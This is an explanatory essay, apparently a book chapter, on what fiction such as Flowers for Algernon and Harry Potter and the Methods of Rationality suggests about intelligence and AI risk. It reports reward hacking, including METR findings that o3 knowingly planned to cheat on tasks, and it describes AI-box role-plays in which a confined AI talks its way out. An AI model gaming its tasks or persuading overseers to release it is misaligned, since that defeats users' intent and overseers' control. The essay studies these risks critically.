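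A good answer removes only one reason for doubt, and the treatment can still fail for other reasons. Bostrom and Sandberg present their method as a supplement to clinical trials. They restated it in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a chapter in a bioethics handbook.

In "The Algernon Argument" (2010), the pseudonymous writer Gwern applied the same method to nootropics, the drugs and supplements people take in the hope of thinking better. He was pessimistic about most of them, with stimulants such as modafinil, which keeps people awake, as the main exception.

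The case for modafinil depends partly on why people sleep. If people evolved to sleep mainly to save energy, a drug that replaces some sleep might do little harm now that food is cheap. But sleep also has other functions, which scientists understand poorly, so Bostrom and Sandberg don't immediately endorse stimulants. Gwern's *'Algernon's Law' directory* lists two papers on sleep and the brain's ability to change its own connections. If sleep is needed for that, someone who takes modafinil to study all night may lose part of what they came to learn. The same person might accept that loss before an important deadline, which would be an example of value discordance. Evolution's failure to produce its own modafinil may not count against the drug, because evolution tries out very few new chemicals. People never evolved to produce penicillin when they fell ill, for example, though it would have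 been useful.

Critics of the law often bring up iodine. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives iodine supplements and coffee as simple things that work. *What is Algernon's Law?* mentions iodised salt as a solution that evolution could not have produced. Iodine is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it protects the brains of people whose diet contains too little of it, whereas an enhancement in Bostrom and Sandberg's sense takes someone beyond the normal healthy state. Coffee is an exception if it makes well-rested people think better, but few would call the improvement major.

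### Whether the law applies to machines

Algernon's law is about changes to an organ that natural selection has been adjusting for a very long time, so it doesn't apply to computers. It matters to the case for superintelligence because it offers a reason why people aren't more intelligent, even though intelligence is so useful. According to the law, more intelligence would have had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits for our ancestors, so people need not be near a natural maximum. The drawbacks that biologists know of, such as difficult births and a need for more food, come from having a body.

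Energy is the clearest example. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns the share is around 60 per cent. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts on average, of which the brain uses about 20. Our ancestors had to find enough food to supply that power. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts would use five million times as much power as one brain.

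A machine doesn't face the trade-off between thinking and finding food that limited the size of the brain, because its owners can buy more electricity if they think the results are worth the cost.

It does not show that intelligence rises with power. An electric kettle uses as much power as a hundred brains. Even among people, brain size is a poor guide to cognitive ability. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33, so brain size accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation (0.33²). A data centre is also not one mind. Its chips may be training a single model or answering unrelated questions from millions of people, and cooling uses some of the electricity.

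Other limits might apply to both brains and machines. For example, beyond some point, extra thinking may achieve little without new experiments, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Algernon's law can't settle whether such limits exist, because it concerns only the drawbacks that kept evolution from making humans smarter.

Engineers face a question that loosely resembles the evolutionary challenge. If a simple change would make an AI system far better, why hasn't a developer already made it? This is reasonable to ask about any claimed breakthrough, but it is a much weaker objection than the biological one. Developers have been searching for decades, not millions of years, and each new generation of chips makes it practical to use ideas that were previously too slow.

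### Clever and cold

Charlie's contempt for the professors is part of the ethical side of the novel. In Reactor's reading of the scene, Charlie starts looking down on others as soon as he can, just as people used to look down on him. In the novel, Charlie comes to believe that intelligence without the ability to give and receive affection leads to breakdown.

The plot is consistent with separating intellect from character, and therefore with the orthogonality thesis, though it could be read as an argument against both. Charlie does his best research during the months when he treats people worst, and he discovers a flaw in the operation that his kinder former self could not have understood. Meanwhile, his life suffers. The orthogonality thesis is about skill at planning and prediction, so a person can accept it and still agree with Keyes that a brilliant man who loves nobody is badly off.

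The novel is not evidence about machines, and Charlie's unhappiness doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because Keyes decided how Charlie would feel. The novel may also mislead readers about why a machine might be indifferent to people. Charlie is cold because he is proud and remembers who laughed at him, but a machine could be indifferent without either reason. Chiang's "Understand" illustrates the thesis better. Its two enhanced men are about equally intelligent, but one wants to perfect his own understanding and the other wants to save the world, and they fight to the death over these goals. That story is also invented, so it doesn't prove the thesis.

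Some arguments about intellect and feeling draw on biology rather than fiction. Yudkowsky suggested in 1996 that particular emotions evolved to switch on particular mental abilities. Frustration, for instance, makes people look for another method. He contrasted this with the *Sphex* wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow and goes inside to inspect it. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. A person would have become annoyed and tried something else. Yudkowsky therefore warned that removing frustration from a human brain might also remove some intelligence.

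He called these links tentative. Even if he was right, they connect intelligence with frustration, not kindness. A machine would need something that does the same job as frustration, such as a rule for abandoning a method that keeps failing. That rule has nothing to do with caring about anyone.

Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Evolution could presumably have given the body a substance with the same effect. It probably didn't because very compassionate people left fewer descendants, perhaps because they spared enemies who later came back. We may still want more compassion, since what was bad for one hunter's family can be good for society. If this is right, natural selection set the human level of compassion by its effect on reproduction, and there is no reason to expect compassion to increase whenever intelligence does. The argument is speculative,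 but it is a better reason than anything in *Flowers for Algernon* to doubt that cleverer people, or cleverer machines, will automatically be kinder.

### More than one dial

After a single operation, Charlie reads faster, remembers more, learns languages and makes scientific discoveries. Many critics of arguments about superintelligence think the central mistake in those arguments is to assume that intelligence is a single quantity that can be raised like this, when it may not be.

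When gwern (2013) posted an essay on Algernon's law to the technology forum Hacker News, one reader objected that anyone can raise an IQ score by practising the questions, so it is unclear whether IQ measures anything. Someone replied that a thermometer also reads higher in hot water than in your armpit, yet it measures temperature. The reply is right that people can fool an instrument that normally works, but it doesn't show that intelligence is a single thing, as temperature is, which is the point in dispute.

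The best evidence that intelligence is a single quantity is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But this pattern is found among people, whose brains all follow much the same plan. It doesn't show that one physical change could improve every ability at once, and a machine built on a different plan could be very good at some tasks and very bad at others. People's abilities can be uneven too. Bostrom and Sandberg cite research that links dyslexia to enhanced or unusual visual and spatial abilities.

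Yudkowsky took the name of his law from Keyes, but on the same page he rejected the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can be turned up. He described the mind as a set of modules that compete for limited resources, so that enhancing one means taking resources from another. In his summary, "Paul gets more neurons, Peter gets less." An enhanced person would therefore be a specialist with blind spots, very unlike Charlie at his peak. Yudkowsky's version is more plausible than the novel's on this point, because anyone who increases one ability has to take the brain tissue from somewhere.

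Most of the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on treating intelligence as a single quantity. To escape human control, a machine would have to be better than people at the skills involved, such as planning, research and persuasion, but it could be bad at everything else. The assumption matters more to the idea of an intelligence explosion. A calculation in which every breakthrough makes a machine a tenth faster treats its ability as one number. If designing AI requires a dozen different skills, and a machine improves quickly at eleven of them, the twelfth may hold up the whole process.

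### Raising human intelligence as an answer to AI risk

Some people who worry about AI now want to raise human intelligence, roughly as Charlie's doctors tried to, in the hope that much cleverer people could work out how to make advanced AI safe. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a blog essay from November 2025, makes the case at length. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, which the essay's writer works on. The essay first appeals to the authority of Yudkowsky, who once proposed Algernon's law and now recommends HIA as perhaps the main way out, provided that someone can first delay the arrival of the most dangerous machines. It then gives other reasons.

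One essay applies Bostrom's "reversal test" by considering whether the world would be safer from AI if people were less intelligent. It argues that it would not, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest possible, so more intelligence would probably make the world safer. The essay concedes that this is not a proof. Its first claim is also open to challenge, because with fewer brilliant engineers, dangerous AI might arrive later and ordinary institutions would have more time to prepare.

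The obvious objection is that many of the cleverer people would build dangerous AI. The essay's best reply is that doing good with a powerful technology takes more understanding than doing harm. For example, it is easier to make nuclear material melt down than to get usable energy from it. People who only want to build a powerful AI can also learn from many failures, while those who want to build a safe one may get only one attempt, so they need to think more carefully beforehand. The essay also predicts that cleverer researchers would be quicker to see the danger in what they were building. This is possible, but clever people are good at finding reasons to continue work they enjoy, and the essay acknowledges that they can deceive themselves.

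Another objection is closer to Keyes's novel. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody knows how to make a mind much more intelligent while keeping its values the same, whether the mind is a person's or a machine's. Defenders of human enhancement answer that an enhanced person at least starts out with human values. Charlie did too, and he changed a good deal. He is fictional, so he isn't evidence that real patients would change, but the commenter's objection doesn't depend on his story.

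Anyone who proposes a way to raise intelligence also has to explain why evolution hasn't already used it. This would be very hard to explain for a single operation that triples intelligence. It would be easier for choosing embryos based on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, because natural selection acts on such variants so slowly that it may not have finished. But the children would need about twenty years to grow up and become researchers, so the plan depends on a long delay in AI development, which enhancement does nothing to bring about.

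### The argument without Charlie

With Charlie and the mouse removed, the argument about the price of intelligence comes down to this.

1. Natural selection has acted on human brains for a very long time.
2. If a mutation could easily have made people much more intelligent without reducing their number of descendants, it would probably have spread by now.
3. A simple way to make people much more intelligent therefore probably has a cost that mattered to our ancestors, unless it relies on something that evolution couldn't produce.
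4. The known costs include extra food and harder births, and machines incur neither.
5. The level at which human intelligence stopped is therefore no evidence of a limit on machines.

The conclusion removes only one reason for thinking that superintelligence is impossible. The story includes the decline, the coldness and the treatment of intelligence as a single quantity only because the plot needs them, so they can be set aside when considering real enhancements. An enhancement might last for life and require nothing more than extra food, or it might improve one skill while subtly damaging another. Only trials on real people could show which.

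## Harry Potter retold: intelligence as power and the duty to save the world

Charlie Gordon becomes cleverer than his doctors but gains very little from it. Cleverness is far more useful in Yudkowsky's own novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which retells J. K. Rowling's children's books. Yudkowsky published it free on FanFiction.net, chapter by chapter, from 2010 to 2015. It has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words, and the Russian printed edition fills three hardback volumes of some 630 pages each.

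In Rowling's books, the dark wizard Voldemort kills Harry's parents, and an aunt and uncle who hate magic raise the boy. At eleven he learns that he is a wizard and goes to Hogwarts, a boarding school for magic. Over seven books he and his friends defeat Voldemort, largely through courage and loyalty. In Yudkowsky's version, the aunt has married an Oxford biochemist, so Harry grows up among science books and arrives at Hogwarts planning to run experiments on magic. Voldemort is cleverer too, and poses as Professor Quirrell, a brilliant teacher who becomes Harry's mentor.

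The fan-written wiki TV Tropes labels *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* a "rational fanfic". In *rational fiction*, characters solve problems by explicit reasoning within consistent rules. It resembles the classic detective story, in which the reader gets the same clues as the detective. In a note before chapter 1, Yudkowsky told readers that the mysteries were solvable and that he meant people to solve them. He also promised that all the science was real, and warned that not everything Harry does is a lesson in wisdom.

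In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist Horgan asked Yudkowsky why he writes fiction. Yudkowsky answered that non-fiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He could use diagrams to explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but to let someone feel what it is like to reason that way, he would have to write a character who does it. By this account, the novel demonstrates a way of thinking and does not argue about AI, though several of its plot devices resemble arguments about AI.

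### Beating the rules of magic

In chapter 2, a witch offers to prove that magic exists by levitating Harry's father. Before she starts, Harry makes both his parents agree on what the result will mean, which is good practice for any test. If his father rises, he can't call it a conjuring trick, and if he stays on the ground, Harry's mother can't claim that magic fails around sceptics.

Harry later gets real power from the same habits, which lead him to two ideas that adults with decades of training had missed. Wizards believe they can transfigure an object (turn it into something else) only as a whole. Harry reasons that the boundaries between objects are just a human way of dividing up matter, and he learns to transfigure part of an object. He also works out that Dementors, creatures that other wizards take to embody fear, really represent death, which lets him destroy one.

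The story resembles the case for AI risk in that a mind that reasons better than the institutions around it may find abilities that nobody is guarding against. But Yudkowsky presents Harry's methods as something for human readers to copy, so the comparison with a machine is an inference. Harry is also not quite an ordinary child, because Voldemort copied part of his own mind into him when Harry was a baby. Quirrell remarks that without that explanation, one would have to suppose that Harry's "stupid author has never met a real eleven-year-old".

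### The mirror

Yudkowsky put the novel's clearest reference to AI in chapter 109. Rowling's first book has a magic mirror that shows people what they most desire. As Ragsdale pointed out in Bustle, its inscription is English written backwards, and when reversed it reads "I show not your face but your heart's desire." Yudkowsky's mirror also has a backwards inscription, which reads "I show not your face but your coherent extrapolated volition."

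Coherent extrapolated volition is a technical term for the aim that Yudkowsky (2004), in a paper of the same name, proposed for a superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, rather than simply do what they now ask for. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

Suppose someone wants a diamond and reaches for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Their *decision* is to take box A, but in a plain sense they want box B, and Yudkowsky calls this their *volition*. Working out the volition is the *extrapolation*. It is easy here because one missing fact explains the mistake. It is much harder to work out what someone would want after a century of reflection, since the answer may depend on what they read first and whom they talked to.

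The word *coherent* refers to agreement, which may also be missing. Suppose three people have finished reflecting and rank three futures from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so there is no single future that the group wants most. A machine that acted only on shared wishes could not choose among these futures, and nobody knows how many important questions are like this one.

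The mirror in the novel does less than its inscription describes. According to Quirrell, it shows each person a world in which one of their desires has come true. Readers on LessWrong argued over whether this counted as extrapolation. One suggested that Dumbledore, the aged headmaster, is already so mature that his extrapolated wishes might look much like his present ones.

Quirrell also tells a legend about the mirror's origin. Some inhabitants of Atlantis foresaw the end of their world and tried to build a device that could grant wishes. They also had to make it avoid the disasters that any sane person would expect from such a device, which according to the legend was "the vastly harder task". Almost everyone else found something more important to do, and Atlantis perished with the device unfinished. The legend is easy to read as Yudkowsky's opinion of AI research, with its few neglected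 people working on safety, though Quirrell offers it only as his favourite among a hundred tales. It separates the power to grant wishes from the ability to grant them safely, but Yudkowsky himself wrote into the story that the second is vastly harder.

### The vow

Near the end, Voldemort captures Harry and plans to kill him, because a prophecy suggests that Harry will destroy the world and Voldemort intends to live in it forever. As an extra precaution, he first forces Harry to promise not to destroy the world, using an Unbreakable Vow, which magic makes impossible to break.

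The vow resembles the idea of making a powerful machine safe by adding a prohibition to whatever goals it has. Nothing in the scene links the vow to AI the way the inscription does, so this comparison is again the reader's. It is useful because the two characters argue within minutes about what the vow covers. Harry points out that it forbids certain acts but does not require him to do anything helpful. It also does not protect Voldemort's followers, most of whom Harry is about to kill.

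Harry then threatens to create a cubic millimetre of antimatter. Voldemort protests that the vow will stop Harry, since it forbids him to take risks with the world. Harry replies that he has estimated the explosion and that it would be nowhere near large enough to endanger the world. He is right about the physics. At the density of water, a cubic millimetre has a mass of one milligram. If it annihilates an equal mass of ordinary matter, the energy released is 2*mc*², or about 1.8 × 10¹¹ joules. This is equivalent to about 43 tonnes of TNT, which would flatten the graveyard where they are standing.

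But Voldemort, who imposed the vow, knows too little science to check Harry's estimate of the danger, so the vow depends on Harry's own judgement. A rule against taking any risk would not help, because every action carries some tiny chance of catastrophe, and so does doing nothing. One clause partly reduces the reliance on Harry's judgement by requiring him to consult his friend Hermione before certain decisions. Anyone who wanted to bind a machine in a similar way would face the same difficulties, without the magic that makes the vow unbreakable.

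### The final exam and the AI box

At the end of chapter 113, Yudkowsky stopped the story and set his readers a "final exam". Harry is naked, holding only his wand, and faces Voldemort and 36 armed followers. Readers had 60 hours to post a way for him to escape immediate death. If nobody did, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending". Harry could use only abilities he had already shown, and no rescuers would come. Yudkowsky also ruled out converting Voldemort, saying that talking to him could not change his "utility function", the goals by which he ranks outcomes.

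Readers sent in an enormous number of answers, and the longer ending followed. In chapter 114, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while silently transfiguring a sliver of his wand into threads of spider silk and looping them round his enemies' necks. He turns the threads into carbon nanotubes, which are stronger and sharper than steel wire, and then pulls them tight.

The exam was an ingenious way around the problem that had stopped Vinge's sequel in the 1960s, because a character can seem far cleverer than any one person if a crowd has done his thinking beforehand. With a nod to Vinge, Yudkowsky told readers that Harry could think of anything they could explain to him. Harry has about a minute to think, but a great many readers had 60 hours each.

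Yudkowsky had played a similar game long before, in the *AI-box* role-plays he began in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer and able to communicate only by text. The other player was the gatekeeper, who had declared beforehand that no AI could talk them into letting it out. Yudkowsky won the first two games. He later played three more for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret.

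Yudkowsky's own wording links the exam to these games. In the rules of the exam, he wrote that it was no use proposing that Harry persuade Voldemort "to let him out of the box" unless you could work out how. He called the next chapter "Shut Up and Do The Impossible", the title of his 2008 essay about the role-plays. Some readers had already made the connection. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015*, which Gondolinian (2015) opened to discuss chapter 109, one of them hoped that the heroes would make good gatekeepers.

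Unlike Harry, the prisoner in the role-plays has only words, and the gatekeeper has to choose to release him. Harry's words only buy him time, and he escapes through an ability his captor doesn't know he has. The role-plays also provide some evidence, unlike the novel, because three people who were confident they would refuse gave in. But five games with volunteers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and no transcripts were published. The volunteers also all faced the same persuasive man, so the games don't show what a machine could do.

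### Heroic responsibility

The novel also discusses what clever people ought to do, most famously in chapter 75. Hermione says that she would have handled a problem at school responsibly, by telling Professor McGonagall. Harry thinks that telling a teacher is only the first step. He calls his own standard *heroic responsibility*, under which "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". If Hermione tells the teacher and the teacher does nothing, Hermione is still responsible for the outcome.

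When a troll later kills Hermione, Harry applies the rule to himself. He tells McGonagall that someone analysing a failure gains nothing by blaming a part of the system they can't change. An engineer might well work this way after an accident, but it is an odd theory of guilt, because people who are too careless to change would bear the least blame.

Harry also regards death as an enemy that people should defeat for everyone. Dumbledore believes that a wise person accepts death, and Voldemort wants to defeat it only for himself. Yudkowsky presented the wish for a longer life to Horgan as a proof by induction: I want to live one more day, tomorrow I will still want to live one more day, and therefore I want to live for ever. The proof is valid if he will still want one more day on every future day, which is a question about psychology. But he told Horgan that he could not imagine himself a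 trillion years on, and that he wanted such a life only in the abstract.

There is a respectable argument for heroic responsibility in a real emergency. When many people see an accident, each may assume that somebody else has phoned for help. If ten witnesses each have an independent 10 per cent chance of phoning, the chance that anyone phones is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If each felt responsible enough to have a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 99.9 per cent. People who worry about AI often think the world is in this position, with everyone waiting for someone more official to act. If they are right, a novel that makes its readers feel personally responsible does some good.

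The same calculation supports the opposite conclusion when the action might be a mistake. Suppose ten well-meaning people could each do something drastic and irreversible, such as releasing a dangerous discovery or sabotaging a laboratory. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the world needs it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again about 65 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues have called this the unilateralist's curse. It is best if everyone feels responsible for calling an ambulance, because an extra call does no harm, but when nobody can undo an act, it is much better if people feel obliged to convince others first.

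Critics also worry that a reader who believes that the fate of the world depends on him, and that the authorities are fools, may stop listening to anyone who could correct him. Cegłowski called this sort of outlook "comic-book ethics" in his 2016 talk. Yudkowsky's more sympathetic readers see the risk too. Some replied that telling the teacher is the right first step, and that heroic responsibility allows you to delegate as long as you check that the job gets done. Another told him that anyone who claims a hero's responsibility should put a heroic effort into working out what a hero ought to do.

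The plot offers some support to both sides. Quirrell talks Harry into his boldest act, breaking into the wizards' prison to free a woman he believes is a helpless victim. She is actually Voldemort's most devoted follower. By chapter 109 Harry reflects that, for all his good intentions, he has mostly been an idiot. But five chapters later he saves the world in about a minute with no help from any institution, and readers may well remember that more vividly than his mistakes.

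### What the novel did to its readers

Some of the book's readers went on to work on AI. The note before chapter 1 pointed readers to job openings at "a related nonprofit". Surveys of LessWrong's members have included a question about how they found the site, with the novel among the possible answers. These surveys reach only people who joined, so they miss readers who gave up on the book or enjoyed it but never joined the site.

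The best-known attempt to use the book deliberately dates from 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on the charitable fund's latest grants, recommended $28,000 for giving copies to about 650 contestants at two mathematics olympiads, the 2019 European girls' competition and the 2020 international one. That comes to about $43 per recipient. The fund never paid, because a private donor stepped in before the fund's parent organisation had decided.

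Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote the case for the grant, argued that the novel teaches scientific thinking by showing a mind at work from the inside. He also reported that a substantial number of the leading people in his community, including some of the grantmakers, had joined because of it. This testimony is useful, but it comes from people the book influenced. An objector on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the novel has little to say about effective altruism, the movement for doing good on the basis of evidence, and that better-suited books cost far less. Habryka answered that he wanted the contestants to think better and independently, and wasn't trying to persuade them to join anything.

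Elsewhere in the report, Habryka wrote that the early arguments for AI risk had seemed "weird" and were hard to test by experiment, and that it took a group of people with the right habits of thought to give them a hearing. He meant this as praise for the group. A sceptic could agree and still worry that a novel which makes such arguments feel natural will do so whether or not they are sound.

A larger effort took place in Russia, without money from the fund. Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, reported that 1,500 winners of olympiads in mathematics and the sciences had received printed copies, including more than 60 medallists from the international contests in mathematics and informatics. The copies came from a crowdfunded print run of 21,000 sets. Hardly anyone had followed up with the winners, though some had received one email about a fellowship,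 and a couple became fellows.

Two mathematics medallists disagreed about the project in the discussion under *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*. One had read the novel ten years earlier, had moved into AI safety partly because of it, and thought the plan very sensible. The other saw no value in giving it to potential researchers. The organiser claimed that roughly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had come to the field through the book, though he called this anecdotal. He also agreed with a commenter that the book influences people mostly by making the surrounding ideas attractive, and little through what it teaches. In May 2026 Samin followed up with data on what olympiad winners think of the novel.

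We can't tell from this how many people the book changed. Every olympiad winner on Samin's list had asked for a copy, and some had already read it. Teenagers who ask for a 1,900-page book about a boy who saves the world by reasoning may have been heading for AI research anyway. To measure the book's effect, someone would have to give it to winners chosen at random and compare their careers with those of the other winners. The 2019 plan came closer to this than the Russian one because every contestant was to get a copy, regardless of interest. Researchers could in principle have compared them with the previous year's contestants.

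Even if the comparison showed a large effect on careers, that would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a book can recruit thousands of people to a good cause or a bad one.

### How far cleverness goes

The most important premise a reader could take from the novel is that intelligence yields power. Harry wins because he thinks better than those around him, but Yudkowsky decided that he would win. The opening lines of chapter 1 describe a glint of silver in the moonlight and black robes falling, and the same images return in chapter 114, when Harry pulls the threads tight. The exam had a solution because Yudkowsky started with the solution and wrote the graveyard scene to fit it.

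Yudkowsky made Harry's victory possible by deciding that part of an object can be transfigured, that no wizard had found this out in centuries, and that Voldemort would leave Harry his wand. Rational fiction makes such choices harder to notice because its rules are consistent. The author can't rescue Harry with a spell invented for the occasion, so the victory feels earned. It is still fictional evidence, which Yudkowsky himself warned against, and it can't count in favour of the premise.

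In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the hostile reviewer su3su2u1 gave the novel one and a half stars out of five, while admiring some of its reworkings of Rowling. The reviewer complains that the plot never makes Harry suffer for his mistakes. This is a little unfair, since his trust in Quirrell leads to the disaster in the graveyard, though he survives it and Hermione comes back from the dead. TV Tropes lists another weakness, that the novel drops the storyline of Harry's search for the real rules of magic. Harry comes up with several weapons, but he never finds the deep theory he came to Hogwarts for.

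Only real cases can show how much power intelligence gives. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Horgan about self-improving machines. Suppose that each improvement enables a machine to find another *k* times as large. If *k* is below 1, the gains add up to 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) times the first one, so a *k* of one half merely doubles it. If *k* stays at 1 or above, the gains have no such limit. Which of these is true depends on facts about algorithms, and he told Horgan that nobody could settle it by psychoanalysing believers. As evidence he cited human evolution, as the *Superintelligence FAQ* does, and chess programs, which kept improving well past the best human players.

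These are better reasons than anything that happens at Hogwarts, but they concern how clever a machine could become, not how much it could then do. A chess program can play itself a million times overnight under rules that never change. Someone developing a drug has to wait for cells to grow, and someone who wants to run a country needs other people to obey. Harry enters a world where almost nobody has tried the experimental method, so valuable discoveries are easy for him to make. In the real world, scientists have already spent four centuries making such discoveries. A great many may remain that only a better mind could make, but we can't learn from the novel how many.

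### Without Harry or the mirror

Without the magic, the claim about power is that an AI system better than people at planning, research and persuasion would overcome the obstacles that better thinking can remove. How much control it would gain depends on what share of obstacles better thinking can remove, and on how quickly it could get past the others by recruiting people, buying equipment or running experiments. Assessing each route to power requires working out which skills it takes, how long the slowest step lasts, and what a less capable but well-prepared defender could do in the meantime.

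Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in a paper years before he wrote the novel, so the idea doesn't depend on the novel's mirror. People often ask for things they wouldn't want if they knew more, so a very capable machine that simply obeyed requests could do great harm. But there may be no way to calculate what people would want with better information, and different people's wishes may still conflict. A machine bound by a vow like Harry's not to cause catastrophe would have to estimate risk, and people who couldn't check its estimates couldn't rely on the vow.

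The duty to act still holds in a more modest form. People who understand a serious and neglected danger should do more than report it once. They should make sure that someone capable is dealing with it, and do what they can themselves. Before doing anything irreversible, they should consult people who disagree with them, because if ten sincere heroes each have a small chance of being wrong, it is quite likely that at least one of them is.

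## Wishes, servants and robot laws as models of AI ethics

Voldemort's vow left Harry free to do anything Voldemort had not thought to forbid. People have told stories about this problem for centuries, usually about a wish rather than a vow, and writers on AI use those stories to explain how an obedient machine could do harm. They also argue about Isaac Asimov's robots, which obey built-in laws, and about fictional servants who want only to serve.

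### Getting what you asked for

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), was among the first to use folk tales this way. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away. The broom has almost drowned him by the time the master returns. Wiener expected similar disasters wherever two very different kinds of agent try to pursue a common purpose. His example was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to win on points.

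In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener discussed "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple wish on a magic paw for £200, then learn that machinery has killed their son at work and that his employer is offering them £200. Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it is so literal. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) quotes, he compared inexorable magic to an inexorable machine, because people have to ask either one the right question in advance.

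The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the problem in mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system's objective depends on only some of the quantities it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may hate the result. Russell called this the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

The argument does not depend on the tales. A maximiser is a system that looks for the highest possible value of its objective. It sets anything the objective leaves out to whatever level raises that value most, even if the gain is tiny.

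Suppose a town has 100 units of money to divide between schools (*a*) and roads (*b*), and the true value of a division is √*a* + √*b*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on either one does less good than the one before. The best division is 50 and 50, which is worth about 14.1. If the town tells a machine to maximise √*a* alone, the machine gives everything to schools, which is worth 10.

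| Schools | Roads | Machine's score (√*a*) | True value (√*a* + √*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The machine has a *misspecified objective*, a goal that leaves out something its makers care about. The town might not notice for a long time. If a weak machine can only move the division from 50 to 75, its score rises by more than a fifth and the town loses about 3 per cent. If a stronger machine also moves the last 25 units, its score rises by another 15 per cent and the town loses more than a quarter of what it had left.

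This result depends on the assumptions that schools and roads compete for the same money and that each extra unit brings less benefit. If roads had their own budget, the machine would gain nothing by cutting it. If the true value were simply *a* + *b*, every division would be worth 100 and leaving out roads would do no harm. If somebody remembered the roads, the town could also add a crude rule that they must get at least 25. The machine would then choose 75 and 25, which is nearly as good as the best division. With ten public services instead of two, the best division is worth about 31.6, while a machine that maximises spending on one of them still produces 10.

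In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that nobody could finish listing everything a wish must specify. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the device to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You would also care about burns, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

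That claim is stronger than his example supports. As he describes the device, it multiplies the ordinary odds of each future by the chance that it lets that future stand. Suppose a rescue by firefighters is ordinarily 10,000 times likelier than a gas explosion. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the device is more than 10,000 times as likely to let it stand as to let the rescue stand. If the device only mildly favored distance, the result would usually be a rescue by firefighters. The danger therefore depends on how strongly the device favors distance as well as on what the wish leaves out.

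### A genie that understands

In many of these tales, the magic doesn't understand what the wisher meant, or doesn't care. Some older warnings about AI relied on the AI not understanding what people want. For example, the Future of Life Institute described a domestic robot whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value.

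Present-day language models usually understand what a user means, and some critics have concluded that the genie problem is over. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" saying that they had misread it. He had never claimed that a superintelligence would be unable to understand human values. He was arguing about how much a machine would have to be made to *want*. A model can know exactly what a user meant and still do something else, so the remaining question is what its training rewarded.

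In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Developers then reward outputs that score well on some measure. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) points out that these measures are stand-ins, such as ratings for helpful conversation and automatic tests for working code. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Rogero also recounts a harmless case of training going wrong. OpenAI wanted to give its models a "nerdy" personality, but the scoring system it built for this happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several models became fixated on them, although nobody had wished for this and no model had misunderstood a request.

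The clearest evidence that models can understand what a user wants and cheat anyway comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts newer models with an earlier AI that went round in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game, with no idea what a race was. When OpenAI's model o3 produced a plan to cheat on a programming task, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of its runs. The rate stayed at 80 per cent when METR asked it not to cheat, and was 95 per cent when METR asked it to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs for each wording, the difference between 80 and 95 per cent is three runs, so the last request probably didn't make cheating more likely,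 but it clearly didn't help much.

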